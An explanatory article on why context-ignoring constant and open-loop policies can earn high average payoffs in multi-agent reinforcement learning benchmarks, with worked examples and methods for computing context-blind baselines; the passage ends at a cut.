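# Constant-output policies in multi-agent benchmarks: how they earn high payoffs and how to detect them

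## Policies, context and average payoff: the background

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer-controlled agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, such as a battle in a video game or a simulated kitchen. Researchers compare learning algorithms on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and usually rank the algorithms by average score. A constant-output policy gives the same output at every step, regardless of what the agent observes or which partners it has. Such a policy can score as well as one that responds to its situation, so the average score alone does not show which kind an algorithm has produced.

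In a simple example game, two players each have a left and a right button, and both see the same lamp, which turns red or green at random at every step. The team earns a point whenever both players press the same button. One trained team presses left on red and right on green, while another team always presses left. After six steps both teams have six points, although only the first team uses the lamp.

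*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. In its "Prediction Game", four agents each choose an action and at the same time predict the actions of the other three. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent normally observes the previous actions of its two neighbours. Teams with these observations scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it. Blind agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it. A network with neither input nor memory can only produce the same output at every step, so a constant policy scored within 4% of the memoryless team with observations.

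### Agents, observations and return

An agent acts in a series of timesteps, and one complete run of the game is an episode. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, which is the information the game gives it. Its history is the record of its observations and actions so far. A policy is the rule that turns this information into an action. The rule may be deterministic, or it may give each action a probability, such as a 70% chance of pressing left.

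The return is the total reward that an agent or team collects in an episode. Context means everything a policy's output could depend on: the current observation, the history, the agent's partner and the parameters of the game, such as the size of a reward.

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a cooperative game all players share one objective, as in the lamp game. In a competitive game one side's gain is the other's loss. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, place mixed-motive games between these two, with objectives that partly overlap and partly conflict. Their benchmark has twenty such games, several modelled on real business relationships. For example, two firms in a joint venture both want it to succeed, but each wants the larger share of the profit.

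The standard mathematical model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of agents, each with its own set of possible actions;
- a set of states, where a state is a full description of the game at one moment, and a probability distribution over starting states;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents;
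- a reward function, which gives one number for the whole team;
- a set of possible observations for each agent, and an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, the game is in some state *s*, which the agents observe only in part. Each agent picks an action based on its own history. The joint action *a* earns the team a reward *R(s, a)* and moves the game to a new state, and each agent then receives a new observation. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected value of *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and joint action.

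In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) and similar work, "decentralised" means that each agent must choose its actions from local information alone. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) points out that with only one agent, the model reduces to an ordinary POMDP. A single agent that cannot see the whole state can compensate by remembering what it has observed. In a team, each agent must also predict what the others will do, and they act on information it does not have. This combination makes the general problem very hard. Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. That result concerns the worst case, so a particular benchmark can be a Dec-POMDP and still be easy.

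Mixed-motive games need a different model, the general-sum stochastic game, because each agent has its own reward function instead of sharing a single team reward.

Most agents in these benchmarks are trained together and then tested together. Self-play strictly means training one policy against copies of itself, but researchers also use the term for several policies that learn side by side. In both cases the partners adapt to each other and can settle on a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works because everyone in the team follows it. For example, a team might settle on always pressing left when always pressing right would have earned just as much.

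### From constant to memory-based policies

Policies differ in how much of their context they use. The table shows four teams in the lamp game, over two episodes with different lamp colours. Both members of a team follow the same rule, so all four teams score six out of six in both episodes.

| Policy | Rule in this example | Episode 1: red, green, green, red, green, red | Episode 2: green, green, red, red, red, green |
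|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Always press left | L L L L L L | L L L L L L |
| Open-loop | Left on odd steps, right on even steps | L R L R L R | L R L R L R |
| Reactive | Left on red, right on green | L R R L R L | R R L L L R |
| Memory-based | Right if the lamp has just changed colour, otherwise left | L R L R R R | L L R L L R |

A constant policy gives the same output at every step and in every context. If that output is a probability distribution over actions, the agent's actions will vary from step to step, but only by chance. Pant and Yu include 101 constant policies in their benchmark as reference points. Each contributes a fixed share of what it has, from 0% to 100%, at every step.

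An open-loop policy depends only on the timestep and on which agent is acting. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes it as playing back a fixed sequence of actions, and calls a policy closed-loop if it takes observations into account. The paper reports that open-loop policies do well on many scenarios of a popular benchmark based on the game StarCraft II.

Reactive and memory-based policies are both closed-loop. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, so the same lamp colour always leads to the same button. A memory-based policy uses the history, so it can respond differently to the same observation. In episode 1, the lamp is green at steps two and three, but the memory-based team presses right and then left.

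Constant policies, open-loop policies and blind agents are all context-blind, meaning that their actions may depend on the time step but not on observations or the partner.

One episode is often too little to tell the types of policy apart. During the first four steps of episode 1, the open-loop team and the memory-based team press the same buttons. The design of the neural network does not reveal the type either. A recurrent network carries information from step to step and is the usual choice when a task seems to need memory, but after training it can have any of the four types of policy, including a constant one.

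### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on mixed-motive games uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Under the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to test language-model agents.

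In a single round, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. But two players who both defect get 1 each, less than the 3 each would get if both cooperated. Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Taking turns exploiting each other gives each player an average of 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

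Three simple strategies appear throughout the literature. Always cooperate and always defect are constant policies. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It counts as reactive if the game includes that move in the current observation. Otherwise, it needs a memory of one round. The next table gives the total payoff over ten rounds for the strategy named at the start of each row.

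| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20.0 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.7 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.0 |

Tit for tat and always cooperate make identical moves and earn identical payoffs unless their partner defects. The averages in the last column also depend heavily on the choice of partners. When these three partners are equally common, always defect earns the highest average. It is a constant policy, yet it outscores tit for tat, the only strategy in the table that responds to its partner.

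### What a benchmark comparison does

Researchers typically compare algorithms by training each one several times, because results can differ a good deal between runs. Each run has its own random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. The researchers then average the trained agents' return over a number of test episodes. For example, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained with ten seeds and measured the average return over 32 episodes at every 5% of training. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends reporting a normalised score for each task and an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) for each environment, both with 95% confidence intervals. Pant and Yu describe the standard practice as producing one ranking of algorithms per environment.

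Tessera and colleagues observe that researchers often interpret success on cooperative benchmarks as evidence that the agents use their history to infer what they cannot see and coordinate on that basis. This inference rests on two premises, that the team scored well and that no team could score well on the task without such reasoning. More seeds and tighter confidence intervals strengthen only the first premise, because the second is about the task. The second premise is false in the lamp game, and further testing with the same teams and rules would not reveal this.

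The same problem arises outside cooperative games. According to Jung and colleagues, most earlier studies of language models in the prisoner's dilemma reported average scores or win rates. A model that cooperates because it has found a trustworthy partner can look the same on these measures as one that cooperates with everyone, but the second is easy to exploit.

An average can also hide differences between runs of the same algorithm. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a donation game, where a donor decides how much to give and the recipient gains ten times that amount. The donor can see the recipient's reputation, and in this setting the best policy is to give only to recipients with a good reputation. With one training method, all three runs ended with an agent that gave the same amount at every level of reputation, and they earned an average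 of 2.71 per interaction. Another method averaged 2.81 over ten runs, and in seven of them the agent's giving did depend on reputation. The gap of 0.10 is smaller than the spread between runs of either method, so average payoff alone barely distinguishes the two methods. But the seven responsive runs averaged 3.06, while the other three earned about 2.22 each.

A constant policy is often right, for example against a partner in the prisoner's dilemma who defects in every round no matter what. A policy is degenerate, in the sense used here, if it ignores context that the task's designers meant to test. In the lamp game, a team that always presses left does what the designers wanted if they were only testing whether two players can agree on a button. But if they were testing whether players can use a shared signal, the team has avoided the test, and its full score reflects the rules more than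 the players. Lin and colleagues use "degenerate" to describe a population of partners rather than a policy. They call a population "degenerate" if the best response to it is a constant output, and "discriminative" if the best response depends on the situation.

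## Why a policy that ignores its context can earn a high average payoff

A policy that responds to its context can beat the best constant policy only if the best action differs between contexts. Its advantage is at most the average payoff that the constant policy loses by taking the wrong action in some contexts. This maximum, the value of context, is the best average payoff a policy can earn with context minus the best it can earn without it. Decision theorists call the same quantity the expected value of perfect information.

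### Deriving the value of context

In a one-step game, context *c* occurs with probability *p(c)*, and action *a* earns *r(a, c)* in that context. For a team, *a* is the joint action. The sums below run over all contexts.

- With context, a policy can pick the best action each time: Σ *p(c)* × [max over *a* of *r(a, c)*].
- Without context, it must pick one action for every case: max over *a* of [Σ *p(c)* × *r(a, c)*].

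The value of context, *V*, is the first expression minus the second. It is never negative, because a policy that has the context can always ignore it. Randomising does not help a constant policy, because its payoff is then an average of the fixed actions' payoffs, which cannot exceed the best of them.

The loss of action *a* in a context is the gap between the best payoff in that context and the payoff *a* earns there. *V* equals the average loss of the best constant action.

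So *V* is zero exactly when at least one action has no loss in every context that occurs. A constant policy that always takes such an action is then a correct solution, as in the lamp game.

*V* is small when one context dominates. Suppose the most common context occurs with probability *p*, and its best action loses at most *L* in any other context. Always playing that action loses nothing in the most common context, so *V* is at most (1 − *p*) × *L*. With *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 1, that is 0.05. *V* is also small when the wrong action earns almost as much as the right one. If two equally common contexts have different best actions, and the wrong action earns 0.9 where the right one earns 1, *V* is again 0.05, even though a constant policy picks the wrong action half the time.

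*V* compares the best possible policies, but trained agents are seldom optimal. An agent that tries to use its context will sometimes misread it. A constant policy avoids these errors, so it can outscore a responsive one even when *V* is positive.

### A worked example

Two agents play a game with two contexts and two actions. Action 1 fits context 1 and action 2 fits context 2. The agents earn 1 if both choose the action that fits, and 0 otherwise. Context 1 occurs 90% of the time.

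A pair that always plays action 1 earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. A pair that always knew the context would earn 1, so the value of context is 0.10.

Now suppose that each agent reads the context correctly 85% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that each plays the action that fits its own reading. The pair succeeds only when both readings are right, so it earns 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The constant pair, which ignores the context, earns almost 0.18 more.

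| Pair | Earns in context 1 | Earns in context 2 | Average at 90/10 | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One always plays action 1, one follows its reading | 0.85 | 0 | 0.765 | 0.425 |
| Both follow their readings | 0.7225 | 0.7225 | 0.7225 | 0.7225 |
| Both always know the context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the two contexts are equally frequent, the order reverses, and the constant pair averages 0.50 while the reading pair averages 0.7225. The reading pair earns the same in both contexts, so its average does not depend on how often each occurs. The constant pair's average equals the frequency of context 1, so the two pairs have equal averages when context 1 occurs 72.25% of the time.

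When the contexts are split 90/10 and each agent reads them with 85% accuracy, an agent does better to ignore its reading and always play action 1. It correctly reads "context 2" in 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5% of all steps and wrongly reads it in 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5%, so by Bayes' rule about 61% of its "context 2" readings are false alarms. The value of context is therefore zero for these agents, although it is 0.10 for agents with perfect sensors. Each agent would need to be right about 94.9% of the time (the square root of 0.9) for a pair that acts on its readings to match a pair that always plays action 1.

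Reading the context helps a team less than it helps a single agent, because one misreading spoils the step for the whole team. If context 1 occurs 80% of the time, a single agent earns more by reading (0.85 against 0.80), but a pair earns more by not reading (0.80 against 0.7225). The disadvantage of reading grows with team size. Five agents would all read correctly only 44% of the time, so a team of five would earn more with a constant output even if both contexts were equally common.

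Raising the stakes in the rare context instead favors the reading pair. If success in context 2 earned 9 instead of 1, either constant pair would average 0.90, while the reading pair would average 0.7225 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.30. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, gives the example of a predator, which may appear rarely but is dangerous to ignore. Benchmarks often score every success equally, so rare situations count for little in the average, even if they are the ones the designers care about.

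### Why neither agent starts reading alone

Agents can also both end up with constant policies in games where reading the context would raise their payoff. Suppose the agents in the 90/10 game now have perfect sensors and both already play action 1 in context 1. Let *x* and *y* be their respective probabilities of playing action 2 in context 2. Their average payoff is 0.9 + 0.1*xy*.

If the partner always plays action 1, then *y* = 0 and the payoff is 0.90 whatever *x* is. Even if the first agent responded correctly to the context every time, the team would still earn nothing in context 2. The same holds with the roles reversed. Neither agent gains by changing alone, so the constant pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is a weak one, because an agent that changes alone does not lose anything either. According to *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025), work on team decision problems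 calls this situation "person-by-person optimality". Each member's choice is a best reply to the others', but the team as a whole could do better.

Imperfect sensors make this trap harder to escape. With 85% accuracy and equally frequent contexts, the team's payoff would rise from 0.50 to 0.7225 if both agents followed their sensors. But if only one does, the payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.425, because its misreadings cause some failures in context 1 and its correct readings gain nothing in context 2. Following a "context 2" reading raises the payoff only if the partner follows its own "context 2" readings more than about 20% of the time.

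In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues studied gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters by small amounts in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. They proved that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any agent that changes its policy alone gets a lower payoff, is a local optimum for these methods, with some complications at the edges of the parameter space. Training that starts close enough to such an equilibrium will tend to stay there. They also proved that agents learning separately from a shared reward make the same updates as a central learner that adjusts all their policies at once, so training separate policies centrally does not by itself keep them from getting stuck at such an equilibrium.

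One example is a two-step game in which the first agent opens with action *a* or action *b*. After *b*, the team earns 5 whatever happens next. After *a*, both agents choose again, and the team earns 10 if their choices match and loses 10 if they differ. Suppose that the first agent always opens with *b*, and that the second would choose *a* between 25% and 75% of the time if the first opened with *a*. The first agent cannot expect more than 5 by opening with *a*, so it stays with *b*. The second agent earns 5 however it behaves, so it has no reason to become more predictable. Since neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, the team is in equilibrium, even though it earns only half the best payoff.

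In their experiment, learning typically moved towards this equilibrium at first and then escaped, and the average payoff over ten runs was close to the maximum of 10. The escape depended on the program's representation of policies, which kept every probability above zero. The first agent therefore still opened with *a* occasionally, which gave the second agent a slight reason to settle on one choice. Unlike in the 90/10 example, two agents who always play *a* also earn 10 in this game. The game therefore shows how a team gets stuck when no member can gain alone, but it doesn't show that escaping requires attention to context.

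Exploration may also be too rare to help. Suppose each agent in the 90/10 game tries action 2 in 1% of context 2 steps. Both try it once in 10,000 such steps, or once in 100,000 steps overall. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Samples with zero return therefore contribute nothing to the update, as *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) points out. Almost every sample from context 2 has zero return.

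Kumar and colleagues studied a bidding agent in repeated auctions, where an agent that always bids too low earns nothing. With one learning method, which also trains a network to estimate future rewards, all three runs at one learning rate improved, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there. Many implementations subtract a baseline from the return, usually a running estimate of the average return, so that zero-return samples also change the policy. In the auction experiments, the baseline steadied learning while the agent still won sometimes, but it could not help the agent recover once the samples contained almost no winning bids. A collapsed bidder is easy to spot because its reward is near zero. In the 90/10 game, the failure to learn in context 2 is harder to spot because context 1 keeps the average payoff at 0.90.

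Signalling games show more fully when groups end up ignoring information. In the simplest version, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, and both players earn 1 if the act fits the state. In Skyrms's example, state 1 occurs 90% of the time, so a receiver who always picks act 1 earns 0.9 on average, whatever the signal. If half the senders always send signal 1 and half always send signal 2, a receiver who responds to signals averages only 0.5. When the two states are equally likely, ignoring the signal also averages only 0.5, so a few responsive players lose nothing against the rest and gain when they meet each other.

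The standard evolutionary model of signaling games assumes that strategies with above-average payoffs spread. When states are equally likely, almost every starting population develops working signals. When they are not, *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports that a whole region of starting points leads to receivers who always choose the act for the likelier state. Random variation in strategies can move a population away from this uninformative outcome. If senders and receivers vary at the same small rate, Skyrms finds that the outcome becomes stable again once the likelier state's probability passes a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. The outcome disappears altogether if receivers vary twice as often as senders.

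Skyrms also notes that as the states become more unequal, populations are more likely to stop communicating, but lose less payoff when they do. So in the games where constant behaviour is most likely to develop, a benchmark that reports only average payoff gives the least sign of it.

Tessera and colleagues, who found conventions of this kind in their Prediction Game, blame benchmark design rather than the learning algorithm, because the same networks learned to use their observations once the task required it. They also suggest in their 2026 paper that agents that do not rely on observations may cope better with noisy or blocked sensors, although they may fail when their partners or the task change.

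### When every passing output scores the same

In the lamp game, a constant team earns the same payoff as a team that follows the lamp. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses this kind of tie for language models trained on pass/fail rewards, where a program marks each output 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average mark. Every model that produces only valid outputs averages 1, whether it repeats one valid answer or spreads its answers over all the valid ones. The objective is the same for all these models, so it does not reward variety.

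Dymetman's argument is about variety among outputs, but the same reasoning applies directly to whether outputs change with context. If a team passes whenever its buttons match, every team that always matches earns the same average payoff, whether or not it watches the lamp. Factors other than the reward, such as the starting point or how easily a network can represent each policy, must therefore determine which of these teams training produces.

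A common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. In theory, as the penalty shrinks, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Dymetman argues that real networks often cannot represent that policy but can easily memorise one valid output. A weak penalty then pushes training towards repeating a single output.

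A toy model that generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three illustrates the argument. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model picks the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce all nine in the right proportions. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that consist of a single repeated symbol. With a weight of 0.1, it put 97% on one of those three.

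The objective alone does not explain that last step. A model that always copies the previous symbol can produce all three repeated sequences. Its output is always valid, and it can stay closer to the starting model than a model that produces a single sequence. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective, but the gradient method failed to find it. Dymetman offers the general argument as a qualitative prediction and does not claim to prove it.

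In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) identify another pressure towards ignoring context, which acts when rewards are uninformative. They trained language-model agents on tasks such as planning and web navigation. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training reinforces or discourages each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all attempts earn the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the update. The training objective also contains regularisation terms, which keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied. These terms apply equally to every prompt, so when the rewards are all the same, they determine the update and push the model towards outputs that do not depend on the prompt.

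Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting prompts into six equal groups by how much the reward varied between attempts. The part of the update that came from the reward grew steadily with this variation, while the part from regularisation stayed flat. When they trained only on the prompts with the most variation, outputs depended more on the prompt and performance improved, which supports their explanation.

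The constant pair in the 90/10 game is an extreme case of this. It always earns 1 in context 1 and 0 in context 2. Because the reward never varies within a context, this kind of training would get no signal from either context.

### Deterministic games

The games so far have had one or two decisions. In a longer game, a context-blind policy can follow a schedule instead of repeating one action, which makes it much stronger. Ellis and colleagues state that if a Dec-POMDP has a deterministic starting state and deterministic transitions, some optimal joint policy is open-loop.

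The game always starts in the same state, and each joint action leads to exactly one next state. A sequence of joint actions therefore determines every state the game passes through, and so the return. In a game with finitely many steps and actions, one of these sequences has the highest return. Any policy produces some sequence in each episode, so its average return is an average over sequences and cannot exceed that of the best one. Each agent can play its part of the best sequence without using context, so using context cannot raise the highest achievable return.

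Hiding information from the agents does not change this, because the argument does not depend on their observations, which may be narrow, noisy or missing. Ellis and colleagues conclude that partial observability matters only in a game with enough randomness to require a response. Even then, the game tests whether agents can compensate for what their teammates cannot see only if the hidden information is relevant to an agent's choices, unavailable from its own observations, and known to a teammate. A benchmark can therefore be formally a Dec-POMDP and still have an optimal solution that replays a fixed sequence of actions.

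The result guarantees that a best sequence of actions exists, but not that it is easy to find. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions per step, and so 125⁵⁰ possible sequences over 50 steps. Learning can therefore still be hard, and closed-loop policies may be easier to learn. The result also requires that the team control everyone whose behaviour varies. A partner with a fixed, deterministic policy is effectively part of the game's rules, but a partner whom the evaluator picks at random from a varied group makes the game random again.

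Researchers encountered this problem earlier in single-agent benchmarks. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the determinism of an Atari benchmark by finding good action sequences and replaying them. The paper proposes "sticky actions", where the game has some probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence then soon stops fitting the situation, while an agent that watches the screen can correct itself.

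A single random event can be enough to make feedback valuable. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent moves up or down twice. Moving down first guarantees 20. Moving up first leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the second move that earns 30 in one state earns 0 in the other. An agent that commits to both moves in advance expects 15 if it starts by going up, so its best plan is to start by going down and earn 20. An agent that sees the state before its second move can go up first and always earn 30, so the value of context is 10.

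However, a benchmark can add some noise and still leave open-loop policies close to optimal. In *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, Li, Park and Levine (2025) analyse single agents that commit to several actions at a time without observing the environment in between. They show that the worst-case loss in payoff depends on how much the outcomes change when an agent replays recorded actions blindly. If the strong form of their condition holds and that change is small, the loss is small too, although it grows with how far ahead the agent's rewards matter.

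In some noisy systems, feedback helps very little however long the task lasts. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, studied the control of a single fluctuating quantity, where a controller learns more from its observations when it acts more strongly. They derived a number that measures how informative the observations are. When it is low enough, no policy can reduce the total cost by more than a constant amount compared with the best open-loop policy, so the average advantage per step shrinks towards zero over a long run.

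At intermediate values, the best policy has an advantage that grows with the length of the task, but a standard controller that acts on its current best estimate does not. When the controller's estimate is close to zero, it acts weakly, so it learns little and its estimate stays close to zero. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues obtained the growing advantage with a policy that occasionally takes a stronger action just to gain information. In such a task, a controller that responds to its observations can score almost the same as one that ignores them, even though a policy that used feedback better would score far higher than either.

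## Finding the score that context-blind policies reach

Before reading any ranking, an evaluator can search for the policy that scores highest on the task while ignoring its context. The highest return found is the context-blind baseline. If a trained algorithm scores no higher, its average return is not evidence that it responds to context.

The search has three stages, in order of cost.

| Search | What the evaluator does | Cost | What a higher score rules out |
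|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sweep | Plays each fixed action for whole episodes and keeps the best | Test episodes only | That the algorithm just repeats one action |
| Open-loop training | Trains agents that receive only the timestep and their own identity | A full training run per seed | That it just follows a schedule, if the search found a good one |
| Blind training | Trains the benchmark's usual agents with every observation blanked out | A full training run per seed | The same, for tasks with too many actions to sweep |

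The best open-loop policy never scores below the best constant policy, because repeating one action is also a schedule. But training often misses the best schedule, so an evaluator should run all the searches and keep the highest score. The searches may still miss a better context-blind policy, so beating the baseline is less informative when they are less thorough.

### Sweeping the constant actions

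Pant and Yu built a constant sweep into Coopetition-Gym, the benchmark of mixed-motive games that they released in May 2026. Its twenty games fall into four groups, which concern mutual dependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity. At each step of every game, each agent decides how much of its endowment to contribute. An action is a single number, so 101 constant policies, one for each percentage point, cover the range finely. The benchmark compares them with 16 learning algorithms, seven reference policies calculated from game theory, a random policy and tit for tat.

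The sweep takes little compute. A typical episode lasts 100 steps, so running one episode for each constant policy takes about 10,000 steps, while a single training run in the main study takes up to a million. If a game has random events, each policy needs more episodes. Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* specifies 100 for most games, which brings the sweep to about a million steps, without any learning. The evaluator should then test the highest-scoring policy again on new episodes, because the highest of 101 noisy averages is usually partly due to luck.

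A coarse sweep can miss the best action. The protocol requires only three constant policies, at contribution levels of 35%, 50% and 75%. The documentation for Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, a two-player game about trust, lists returns of 98.6, 112.8 and 134.2 for these policies, and 145.2 for IPPO, in which each agent learns separately with a standard policy-gradient method. The constant policies' returns are still rising at 75%, and if they kept rising at the same rate, full contribution would earn about 155, more than IPPO. These figures are only illustrative, because they do not match the paper, where returns in the trust games average tens of thousands, and Coopetition-Gym's *Benchmark Results* page describes the full results as forthcoming.

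The sweep also only tests policies in which all agents contribute the same percentage. When one partner depends heavily on the other, the best fixed contributions may be unequal. Trying every combination means testing 10,201 policies for two agents and more than ten billion for five. An evaluator can instead adjust one agent's contribution at a time. This search may stop at a combination that no single change improves, even if a better one exists, so it helps to repeat it from several starting points.

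### Comparing trained algorithms with the best constant action

Pant and Yu measure each algorithm's return *R* against the return *R*ref of a reference policy:

gap = (*R* − *R*ref) / |*R*ref| × 100%

The meaning of a positive gap depends on the reference. In the games about mutual dependence, the reference is a Nash equilibrium, which constant policies can sometimes beat easily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who always cooperate earn three times as much as they would at the equilibrium, where both always defect, so the gap is +200%.

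In the five collective-action games, the reference is the highest return that any fixed action can earn, so the gap in these games compares an algorithm with the best constant policy. ISAC, in which each agent learns separately and gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied, was the strongest algorithm. Pant and Yu report that it beat the reference in all five games, by 0.62% to 1.29%, and with every random seed. The table shows averages over the five games for ISAC and some of the other policies. MASAC and MAPPO are algorithms whose agents share information during training.

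| Policy | Average return | Share of best constant action |
|---|---|---|
| ISAC | 1,272,300 | 101% |
| Best constant action | 1,260,179 | 100% |
| MASAC | 1,193,689 | 95% |
| Tit for tat | 610,835 | 48% |
| MAPPO | 89,460 | 7% |
| Random | 56,780 | 5% |
| IPPO | 38,490 | 3% |

ISAC is the only trained algorithm with a higher average than the best constant action. One game with very large payoffs accounts for 87% of the reference total, so these averages mostly reflect that game.

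ISAC's lead of about 1% is also uncertain, because Pant and Yu report two values for the reference average that differ by 2.8%. The lead is measured against 1,260,179, the average of the five reference returns they list game by game. Their ranking table gives 1,295,480 for the same average, which would put ISAC 1.8% below the best constant action. The ranking table is more likely to be wrong, since the game-by-game figures reproduce ISAC's own average almost exactly.

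Even if the lead is real, it does not show that ISAC responds to context. Pant and Yu attribute it to "adaptive action sequences", but a fixed schedule might score as well. Agents in these games build up loyalty by contributing over several steps, and loyalty raises their later payoffs. Loyalty gained in the last few steps has little time to raise payoffs, so a fixed schedule that contributes less towards the end might beat every constant policy.

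Replaying the actions from one of ISAC's episodes, with no agent observing anything, is a simple check. The payoffs follow deterministically from the contributions and the game's internal state, so if the starting state is also fixed, the replay must produce the same return. In that case, ISAC's lead over the best constant action shows only that the timing of actions matters.

For the other fifteen games, Pant and Yu do not compare the trained algorithms with the best constant action. Their ranking table leaves out the constant policies, although they say the released results include them.

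### Why a random policy is not a substitute

Many benchmarks include a random policy as their lowest baseline. An algorithm that beats it has learned something, but possibly only which action to repeat. In the collective-action games, MAPPO earned 58% more than the random policy but only 7% of what the best constant action earned.

Random play is especially weak in teams, because teammates who act at random rarely make matching choices. Trade Comm, a two-player communication game, is an example. In a version with twelve items, each player receives one at random and sees only its own. The players take turns announcing one of twelve words to each other. Each then privately proposes a trade by naming an item to give and an item to get. Both earn 1 if each offers its own item and asks for the other's, and 0 otherwise.

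| What the players use | Best average return |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with random proposals | 1/20,736 |
| Nothing, with fixed proposals | 1/144 |
| Their own items, but no announcements | 1/12 |
| Their own items and both announcements | 1 |

Each player has 144 possible proposals, only one of which is right in a given deal. Two players who propose at random therefore succeed once in 144 × 144 = 20,736 games. Two players with fixed proposals can agree in advance that one always offers an apple for a pear and the other a pear for an apple. They succeed whenever they hold those two items, which happens once in 144 games. The context-blind baseline is therefore 144 times the random score but less than 1% of the optimum.

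A task like this is a good test of communication because the evaluator can calculate the baseline instead of searching for it, and almost all of the score depends on context. However, players can beat this baseline without listening to each other. If each player assumes that the other holds the same item as itself, they succeed in one game in twelve. One-way announcements cannot improve on this, because the player who hears nothing still has to guess the other's item. A team that averages 0.08 therefore scores about twelve times the context-blind baseline without giving any evidence of communication. To test for a particular skill, an evaluator needs to know the best score possible without that skill, which may be well above the context-blind baseline.

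### Open-loop policies in StarCraft

The best-known open-loop test was done on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). In each of its 14 maps, every agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI, and the score is the share of battles won. In the original version, every battle on a given map starts with the same units in nearly the same places. By 2022, SMAC was perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents, and the best algorithms won almost every battle on most maps.

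Ellis and colleagues trained closed-loop and open-loop versions of two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO is a policy-gradient method that uses a central estimate of the team's future return during training. QMIX learns Q-values, which estimate the future return from each action, and combines the agents' values into one for the team. The closed-loop agents received their usual observations plus the timestep. The open-loop agents received only the timestep and their own identity, so they could not see allies or enemies.

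On four maps (`bane_vs_bane`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `2s3z`), open-loop MAPPO did as well as MAPPO with full observations. On `8m_vs_9m` and `27m_vs_30m` it did much worse than the closed-loop version but still won often. Open-loop QMIX was then trained on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved. Overall, the open-loop policies did significantly worse than the closed-loop ones, but they failed completely only on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` and `5m_vs_6m`, where neither algorithm learned a good one.

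If one algorithm fails to find a good open-loop policy, that is weak evidence that the map requires agents to watch the battle. On `2c_vs_64zg`, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, while open-loop QMIX did well with the same information.

The open-loop agents did have one source of context, the list SMAC gives each agent of the actions it can currently take. An attack on an enemy appears on the list only when that enemy is within range, and both versions of the agents used the list. An agent that always prefers to attack enemy 3 will therefore do so as soon as enemy 3 comes close and do something else until then, so its actions depend on the battle even though its preferences are fixed. Ellis and colleagues noticed a related effect in a later experiment and suggest that the list encourages agents to put heavy weight on attacking, because the game only allows attacks that are possible. A policy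 without this list might win fewer battles, so the strict context-blind baseline on these maps may be lower than the published results suggest.

### Predicting Q-values from the timestep

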